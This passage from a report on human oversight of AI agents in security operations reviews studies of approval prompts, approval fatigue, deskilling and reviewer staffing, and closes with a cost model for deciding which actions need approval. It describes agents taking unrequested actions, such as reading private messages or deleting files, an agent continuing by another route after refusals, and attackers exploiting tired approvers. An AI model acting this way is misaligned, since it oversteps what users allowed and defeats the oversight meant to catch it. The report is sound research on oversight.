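If a law, a contract or the board requires a person to make every decision, the agent can't act alone, so a simple trial comparing analysts with and without AI is enough. A SOC that could let the agent act alone needs the more demanding design to find out whether an analyst's approval would improve the result.

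## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Analysts who judge alerts decide what has happened, but approving an agent's action means deciding what should happen next, often mid-task while the agent waits. The agent may have misread the evidence, or read it correctly and then tried to do more than anyone asked. The most informative experiments on whether people notice these mistakes come from outside security, and most participants were ordinary computer users or people who work in software.

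### Three ways of asking for permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated personal assistant through one scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request: buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, phoning the airport, posting publicly that the user was travelling, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

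One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, an AI model had already reviewed the actions. It let eight run and passed ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

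| | Approve every action | AI reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked, by a person or a rule | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked less than the group with AI review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

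The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then usually approved the requests. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. They couldn't have known what would come up that day, so "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

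It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more than people who hadn't. People most opposed to an action could choose "never" and so weren't asked about it, which raises the approval rate among the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group even counting those that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment didn't test this. People in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

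The result for AI review is a problem for any SOC that plans to send only doubtful actions to a person. Seven of the ten prompts in that group were for unrequested actions, and people were told in the instructions that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Each person saw eight fewer prompts because the AI chose which actions to ask about, but there is no sign that this made anyone more careful with the remaining ten.

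An unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% of people allowed the call to the airport, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. Approvals that contradicted people's own earlier answers are clearer failures. Before the task, people with standing rules had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the unrequested actions they were later asked to approve, but they approved 24 of these.

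Asking people about every action was also useful. On average, they refused about four of the seven unrequested actions and fewer than one of the 11 necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. But the session had only 18 prompts, all written in plain language, and no real money or data was at risk.

### One bad request among dozens

People do much worse when bad requests are rare and the session is long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

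Yan's participants refused 60%, probably because deciding was their only task and more than a third of the requests went too far. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding tasks, and saw one bad command among many routine ones. The code also wasn't theirs, so some may not have cared what happened to it. Anthropic published the result to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most of these prompts, so it has an interest in showing that people do badly.

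Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That rate alone is weak evidence of whether they catch mistakes, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which is more informative. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than caught errors, but they suggest that people read the plans, even if a plan can't reveal every later error.

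Even an attentive user can miss an agent's mistakes if the approval prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. An analyst would have the same difficulty with a request to isolate a machine called "FIN-0231" if nothing indicated that it runs the payroll.

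These reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since people are less likely to report a file that an agent didn't delete.

Attackers may also learn to exploit tired approvers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. An attacker could set off dozens of minor alerts in a SOC so that the analyst is approving requests out of habit by the time the important one arrives.

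### Checking work after the agent has finished

If people struggle to judge an agent's single actions, they might judge its work better from the result and a record of how it got there. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

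In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, though the cart held two.

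In the second study, the researchers condensed the record in three ways: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. People used each design on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. It often did, but a sensible series of steps can still include an error such as a wrong price.

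The third study combined the checklist with the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each checked four answers per display, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes and free use of the web:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
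| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Going by the published averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected fewer right answers than the two they rejected with the ordinary display. So the new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed. The study had only 12 people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain, and it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

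The extra confidence may have come from how the checklist was made. The researchers prepared it from the agent's own account, as an automatic version would probably have to be, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A containment request with five ticked boxes could give an analyst the same extra confidence if all five ticks came from the agent requesting approval.

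Visible failures reliably get people's attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks missed. People readily spotted the visible failures but often overlooked the defects that the checks missed, while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code with generic tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one person admitted not looking at much of what the agent does "unless it is not working".

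A wrongly closed alert in a SOC is this kind of silent defect. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial often missed a similar error, in which emails had been wrongly cleared.

### Careful about the code, less careful about the actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 professional developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

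Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can read a file of passwords or send data to an outside service without leaving a trace in the code. Similarly, an analyst who closely reads an agent's incident report won't learn that the agent also searched the finance director's mailbox unless the report includes it. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, so many of the others would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

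People were somewhat more careful where the danger was obvious. 21% often approved reading secrets without close review, compared with 36% for connecting to the internet or other outside services. But developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents reported less care than those who knew of none. In the first group, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% in the second. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

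These are self-reported habits rather than observed mistakes, and approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be reasonable. The survey also can't explain the link with awareness. Perhaps the people who know most about agents rely on watching them instead. Encouragingly, developers who inspect changes line by line also looked more closely at four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to inspect before approving may help.

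Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people decide whether to approve an agent's permission requests, through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

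People who say they read carefully may not, since fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command. The testers were a different group doing different tasks, but people judge their own vigilance poorly, as the confident participants in the display and coding studies did.

Correctly refusing an agent's request may not prevent the mistake. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An analyst could have the same problem after refusing to let an agent isolate a server, if the agent then blocked the server's traffic at the firewall. The analyst would have caught the mistake when asked for approval, but the firewall block would still take the server offline.

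### Approving less and interrupting more

Some experienced users seem to have concluded that approving each action isn't worth the trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

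Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of care. New users check each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In SOC terms, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. On this view, effective oversight depends on a person being able to intervene at the right moment, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

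The data fit that reading but don't establish it. They average everyone with a given amount of experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who stopped approving each action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some of the rise may come from users who no longer get prompts and so have to interrupt the agent to stop it, where before they could have refused at the prompt.

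In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering, and the figures don't show how many prevented harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but these users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

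Other evidence is mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some evidently do both, depending on the task. People also seem to watch more for misdirected work than for dangerous actions. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a poor approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

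Whether it is too lax to watch an agent instead of approving its actions beforehand depends mostly on how fast the damage happens. If an agent spends 20 minutes following the wrong lead, someone who checks on it occasionally can redirect it with little lost. Removing approval prompts probably also does little harm in such cases, if people catch only one dangerous command in 20 by the end of a long session. But a deletion can finish in a second, before anyone watching can react. For an action like that, even a poor check beforehand is better than watching it happen, unless something other than a person can block it. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch by watching, so the argument that watching is generally better is still untested.

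### How far this applies to security staff

Yan's 40% is not an estimate of how often analysts would approve a wrong containment, because her participants were deciding what they themselves wanted. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance. Analysts have to establish a fact, such as whether an intruder controls an account, and they have training and tools for doing so. The finding about "ask" rules probably applies better to security, because a security chief who can't foresee every case has the same reason as Yan's participants to leave decisions for later.

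Analysts also have more at stake than people in a simulation. Banstola and colleagues note that the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. The six analysts in their study changed a third of the agent's verdicts, so they weren't simply accepting its output. But the agent couldn't change any system, so the study didn't test how people approve actions. Responsibility also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since the developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than their peers.

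Requests may be easier to understand in a SOC, since "Lock this account" is much clearer than a line of code. The evidence behind the request is harder to judge, as in the aquarium task, where the answer looked fine but one input was a guess.

The biggest unknown is how rare bad requests will be. An analyst team that gets 130 containment requests a day would see about nine wrong ones a week if 1% were wrong, the rate implied by Microsoft's stated confidence for its automatic containment. The analysts would stop five or six of these if they caught errors as often as Yan's participants refused unrequested actions, but only about one if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers. With one bad request in a hundred, their situation is much more like the testers', although trained analysts with time to investigate should do better than people clicking through a coding task.

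As Anthropic points out, people can test, compare and review software before they release it, so a developer can let an agent run and still catch many mistakes before they matter. Analysts mostly lack this advantage, because containment takes effect at once. The result about silent defects probably carries over best to analysts' work. People who were good at noticing when an agent's work had broken were poor at noticing when it only looked finished, and much of a triage agent's output is alerts that look finished.

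## People: attention, skill and staffing

The people in those experiments missed mistakes within a single session. Months of the same work may make reviewers even worse at catching mistakes, because they may lose the skill they need to recognize them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic version of this argument, about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, mostly rare, abnormal cases. These cases take more skill than routine work, but people no longer do the routine work that kept them skilled.

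After years of watching an automated plant, an experienced operator may handle it like a beginner when something goes wrong. The operator's knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, while the next generation of operators would never have done so.

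An operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control, while somebody called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Constant watching doesn't solve this, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

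A SOC differs from a chemical plant in ways that help the analyst, who can look up what happened earlier and often has minutes to decide. A queue of alerts is also busier than a quiet display, so the half-hour limit applies best to someone on the loop, watching an agent that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge's point about knowledge probably carries over better, because an analyst who hasn't investigated a compromised account by hand for a year still has to judge whether the agent looked in the right places.

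### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent does less of the searching and doubting that builds judgment, and so becomes a worse supervisor. They argue that current products speed this up because agents produce more text than anyone can read, and because the person they keep asking for approval is usually the one who wants the task finished.

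They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents themselves worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, such as approval of the output. A tired reviewer might approve a doubtful plan because its explanation reads well, when an alert one might have refused it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident explanations that are easy to skim, even if the developer doesn't intend this, and the next reviewer will look even less closely.

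The same loop could occur in a SOC through the alerts that agents close. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, nobody independently checked the "harmless" verdicts that analysts accepted. If a SOC treated such verdicts as correct answers when training the agent's next version, that version would learn to classify the kinds of attack the agent had missed as harmless.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues includes no experiment, but other researchers have measured parts of its argument. People accept wrong suggestions from machines and take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Early evidence from brain recordings also suggests reduced connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But these findings mostly concern what people do while they have AI help. They don't establish the paper's central claim, that the same person becomes a worse reviewer after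 months of overseeing agents. The feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", is also untested.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as the work unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Their reply is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve less and interrupt more, which could be a sign of either adaptation or decline.

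They argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem. Both still need an attentive reader, both can be wrong, and neither shortens a shift. The experiment at Microsoft Research, in which a clearer display made people more confident about the errors they missed, supports this argument.

Others object that oversight will become unnecessary once AI reliably does what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI can be this reliable, and that training on people's preferences can't make it so if those people no longer notice faults. They say less about a weaker objection, that reviewers getting worse at noticing faults matters less when agents make fewer mistakes. But if Bainbridge is right, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that take the most skill to catch.

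### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

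The study had no comparison group of centres without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary published by the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be due to chance.

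Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, so losing skill in three months would be odd. They may instead have got used to the software pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. A SOC would need to know whether its analysts had lost skill or become less careful, because a careless habit might disappear quickly, while lost skill would take retraining.

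A Norwegian trial suggests that the effect, if real, doesn't last. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the less experienced, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The difference between the before and after rates was not statistically significant for either group.

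A lasting fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors is still within the margin of error. The AI also made little difference to what they found while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Polish doctors were tested while they still used AI on other days, which may be closer to the situation of an analyst whose agent is unavailable for an afternoon.

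Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), treats the Polish result as a reason to investigate further. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the field evidence for lost skill as one contested study plus small or correlational findings.

No published study seems to have measured lost skill in a SOC. The study of the university SOC comes closest. After about three months with the agent, which analysts called the Companion, one told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". While it was offline, three analysts asked when it would be back. That is evidence of reliance, but the researchers didn't test how well these analysts worked without it. The first analyst also said the agent left more time to investigate a ticket in depth, which could build skill. Consultancy forecasts of how much expertise SOCs will lose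 by a given year are therefore not based on measurements from SOCs.

### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies, drawn mostly from research on automation and interface design. The evidence for them varies in strength, and little of it comes from people overseeing agents.

A SOC can have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This prevents anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls their judgment towards it, and leaves a record of how often the two disagree. It is less clear that this improves accuracy. In the trial where clinicians worked with a version of GPT, they scored slightly higher when the AI gave its opinion first. The practice also takes time, so a SOC could limit it to a few serious decisions or use it for training.

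A SOC can also plant known errors among the agent's requests and see whether reviewers catch them. This is the most direct test of whether review works, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer who misses one might be given a break, a different task or retraining. Software has to block the planted actions, since a reviewer may approve a fake request to isolate the payroll server.

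Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, would probably reduce this loss of trust. It would also give them the quick feedback that their ordinary work rarely provides. But a SOC can learn only a limited amount about one person from a small number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 50% to 90%. A SOC would get a useful estimate of the whole team's catch rate much sooner.

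The oldest evidence for breaks and rotation comes from the attention experiments that Bainbridge cites. For approval prompts, it may make more sense to time breaks by the number of requests than by minutes, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. That test doesn't show whether a break would have restored their attention. When reviewers change, the new one lacks the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build, and an attack may already be under way.

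To maintain skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if they can't, practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI. But the Polish doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without AI after it arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, doing nearly half their work unaided didn't prevent it.

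Unaided work on live alerts gives analysts very little practice at recognizing attacks. In the large SOC cited by Ndichu and colleagues, about one alert in 10,000 was a true attack. At that rate, an analyst who investigated 20 alerts by hand every working day would see a real attack about once every 500 working days, and would mostly practice dismissing alerts. Analysts therefore need to get the rest of their practice from old incidents and simulations. Since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

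Reviewers should also gain nothing from approving an action. An analyst has a reason to approve quickly if a manager counts closed tickets, or if the agent is doing the analyst's own work. Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to give the review to someone else and drop targets that reward volume. This might help, but they don't measure how much. The open-source maintainer who refused the agent's code in the AISI incident had nothing to lose by doing so. However, a separate reviewer will often know less about the case and need longer to judge it.

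### The cost of monitoring reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how reviewers behave. Warning signs would include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who disagree with the agent less as a shift goes on. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy whatever their employer measures. An analyst who knows that the SOC flags reviews shorter than 30 seconds can decide immediately to approve a request, then wait half a minute to click.

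The measures can mislead even if nobody games them. Mitchell and colleagues write that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But in the university SOC, analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of 108 tickets and changed its verdict on 36, so they reviewed at least 19 tickets without asking the agent anything.

A SOC can limit the harm by restricting who sees the data. In the university study, only the researchers, not the SOC's managers, had access to the agent's logs. A SOC could also report the results of planted errors for the whole team, which would protect individuals and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few cases.

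### New roles and junior analysts

According to SiliconANGLE, theCUBE analyst Jon Oltsik expects organizations to need AI penetration testers, who attack a company's own agents to find their weaknesses, and AI governance specialists, who track changing regulations and the limits on agents. Both jobs use human judgment to test agents and set their limits, as critics of approval recommend, rather than to approve actions one by one. But the testers need to understand attacks and the governance specialists need to understand the business, and many people gain that knowledge as junior analysts.

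*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the basic triage and log analysis, the industry will destroy the training ground for its future experts. This is plausible and close to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, but it is still a prediction. The medical evidence on beginners is mildly encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI and did no worse than before once it was removed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had AI during their first training later performed better, although they studied only six doctors. In both cases, however, the beginners carried out the whole examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, and a junior analyst doesn't get that practice when an agent closes the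 alerts.

Analysts may also learn less from routine triage than this argument assumes. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) write in *Toss If Perishable* that entry-level analysts rely heavily on playbooks, and that those who can't move past them often stagnate. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to provide the intelligence. Hahn and colleagues distinguish skills that "perish", such as knowing one tool's features, from reasoning that lasts, such as deciding where to start and how pieces of evidence connect, based on conversations with a commercial SOC.

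The researchers built two mock incidents to teach that reasoning. Trainees received a service ticket, a network diagram and a list of who was allowed to access what. They had to request any further data and, in the first incident, explain to a researcher why they wanted it. The researchers had turned the logs into short, readable tables, so trainees didn't need to know any particular security tool. At the end, each trainee wrote a report on what had happened and how to fix it.

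The 25 students enjoyed the sessions and thought they would help their careers, but the study had no comparison group trained in another way. The 50 participants in *EduSOC* (2026), a simulated SOC where students work with AI incident responders, reported more confidence in their abilities, but whether they became more competent has yet to be tested. The exercises are promising because they make trainees choose what evidence to look for, which reading an agent's finished report does not.

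A simpler approach is to have people learn the work by hand first. Most analysts in the university SOC are students who work 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years. Managers gave the agent only to the more experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the job, so that wrong information would be less likely to get past them. A SOC that copies this has to leave beginners some alerts that the agent could have closed faster, and pay for the extra time.

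### How many reviewers a SOC needs

The basic calculation is short:

reviewer hours per day = alerts per day × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60

A SOC with Crogl's 4,330 daily alerts that sends 3% of them to a person needs six and a half hours a day at three minutes per review. But the three analysts who used the university SOC's agent most took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, even with the agent's report in front of them. At those speeds, the same SOC would need far more hours:

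| Minutes per review | Hours per day if 3% of alerts go to a person | Hours per day if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (assumed) | 6.5 | 22 |
| 7.6 | 16 | 55 |
| 9.9 | 21 | 71 |
| 20.6 | 45 | 149 |

The measured times include interruptions and the wait for the agent's report, and approving one action may be quicker than closing a ticket. But the total workload depends on the average time, which a few long investigations can raise well above the median. A SOC should time its own reviews before relying on any of these rows.

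At 9.9 minutes per review, the 21 hours of reviews would require three analysts if each reviewed for a full eight-hour shift. If breaks, handovers, training and unaided work leave each analyst five hours for reviews, the SOC needs five analysts, two more every day. It may need others at night, when someone has to be available even if only a few requests arrive.

A SOC that can't hire has to work out how many reviews its current staff can handle. Three analysts with five hours each have 900 minutes, enough for about 90 reviews, or 2% of the alerts. If its rules require more reviews than that, some requests will wait or the analysts will have to spend less time on each one.

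## Process: which decisions wait for a person

If three analysts can properly review only about 90 requests a day, a SOC has to choose which requests they review. Many practitioners now follow much the same rule, which IANS reported from Black Hat. They automate defensive tasks that are reversible and high-volume, and keep human approval for actions that could disrupt the business or do permanent damage.

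The rule settles the easy cases. An agent can end a suspicious login session by itself, but it should ask before deleting a database. The rule is less helpful when an action is reversible but expensive, or risky but urgent.

### Sorting actions by what staff can undo

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how one company applied the idea. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm, has an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

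| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the employee confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Correcting a link between two systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the top row as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. The IT desk can reset a password again, but if an impostor requested the first reset, nobody can take back the emails they read. With an audit every two weeks, the impostor might also have the account for days. A SOC therefore has to consider what an action leads to, as well as whether software can reverse the command:

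| Action | How staff undo it | What the company has still lost |
|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | A minute or two |
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | Some of its owner's working time |
| Shut down a payment server | Restart it | The payments it missed |
| Reset a password for an impostor | Reset it again | Whatever the impostor read or copied |
| Wipe a laptop | Restore a backup | Recent files and evidence of the attack |
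| Delete logs | They usually can't | The record that investigators need |

Copying Dayos's tiers would cause a different problem in a SOC. Locking an account changes someone's permissions, so it would fall in the bottom row and the agent could never do it. That restriction makes sense for ordinary IT requests, which can usually wait until morning, but a stolen account often needs to be locked sooner. None of Dayos's three questions covers the harm a delay could cause.

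### Weighing a mistake against a delay

A SOC can put both costs into one calculation. Suppose an agent wants to act against a suspected attack. If it acts at once, the company pays for a mistake whenever the threat turns out not to be real. If it asks first, a reviewer will stop some of those mistakes, but a real attack continues during the wait, and the reviewer may wrongly refuse. The agent should ask when the expected saving is greater than the expected cost:

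(1 − *p*)*qC* > *p*(*dt* + *sL*) + *r*

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the threat is real | 0.9 |
| *q* | Chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action | 0.8 |
| *C* | Cost of a wrong action | $200 or $500,000 |
| *d* | Damage per minute of delay | $50 |
| *t* | Delay in minutes | 15 |
| *s* | Chance that the reviewer blocks a right action | 0.1 |
| *L* | Loss if the reviewer does so | $20,000 |
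| *r* | Cost of the review | $20 |

The left side is the saving, given a 10% chance that the action is a mistake and a reviewer who stops 80% of mistakes. The right side is the cost of asking, which here is 0.9 × (50 × 15 + 0.1 × 20,000) + 20 = $2,495.

If the agent is about to end a login session and a mistake would cost $200, asking a person first saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = $16. That is far less than $2,495, so the agent should act at once. If it is about to shut down a payment server and a mistake would cost $500,000, asking saves $40,000, so the agent should wait for an answer. With these figures, asking breaks even when a mistake would cost about $31,000.

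Real SOCs will have only rough estimates of these numbers, but those are often enough. For the login session, the cost of asking is more than 150 times the saving, and for the payment server, the saving is 16 times the cost. Either ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. SOCs need careful figures only for actions near the break-even point.

The inputs *p* and *L* are easy to get wrong. *p* should be the chance that the proposed action is the right response, because an action can be a mistake even when the threat is real. For example, the agent might propose shutting down a whole server when locking one account would stop the intruder. The estimate of *p* should come from the agent's past results rather than its stated confidence. *L* should allow for the disruption that even a right action causes. Shutting down the payment server stops payments even if there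 is an intruder on it, so *L* is the damage the shutdown would prevent minus the loss from the stopped payments.

The test doesn't cover alerts that the agent closes, which need a separate check, such as a regular audit of a random sample.

### Tired reviewers and faster attacks

The same action can need approval in one situation and not in another. Each row of this table changes only the inputs named:

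| Situation | Cost of asking | Ask if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2,495 | $31,000 |
| More accurate agent (*p* = 0.99) | $2,743 | $343,000 |
| Tired reviewer (*q* = 0.05) | $2,495 | $499,000 |
| Eight-hour wait (*t* = 480) | $23,420 | $293,000 |
| Faster attack (*d* = $2,350) | $33,545 | $419,000 |
| Tired reviewer and faster attack | $33,545 | $6.7 million |

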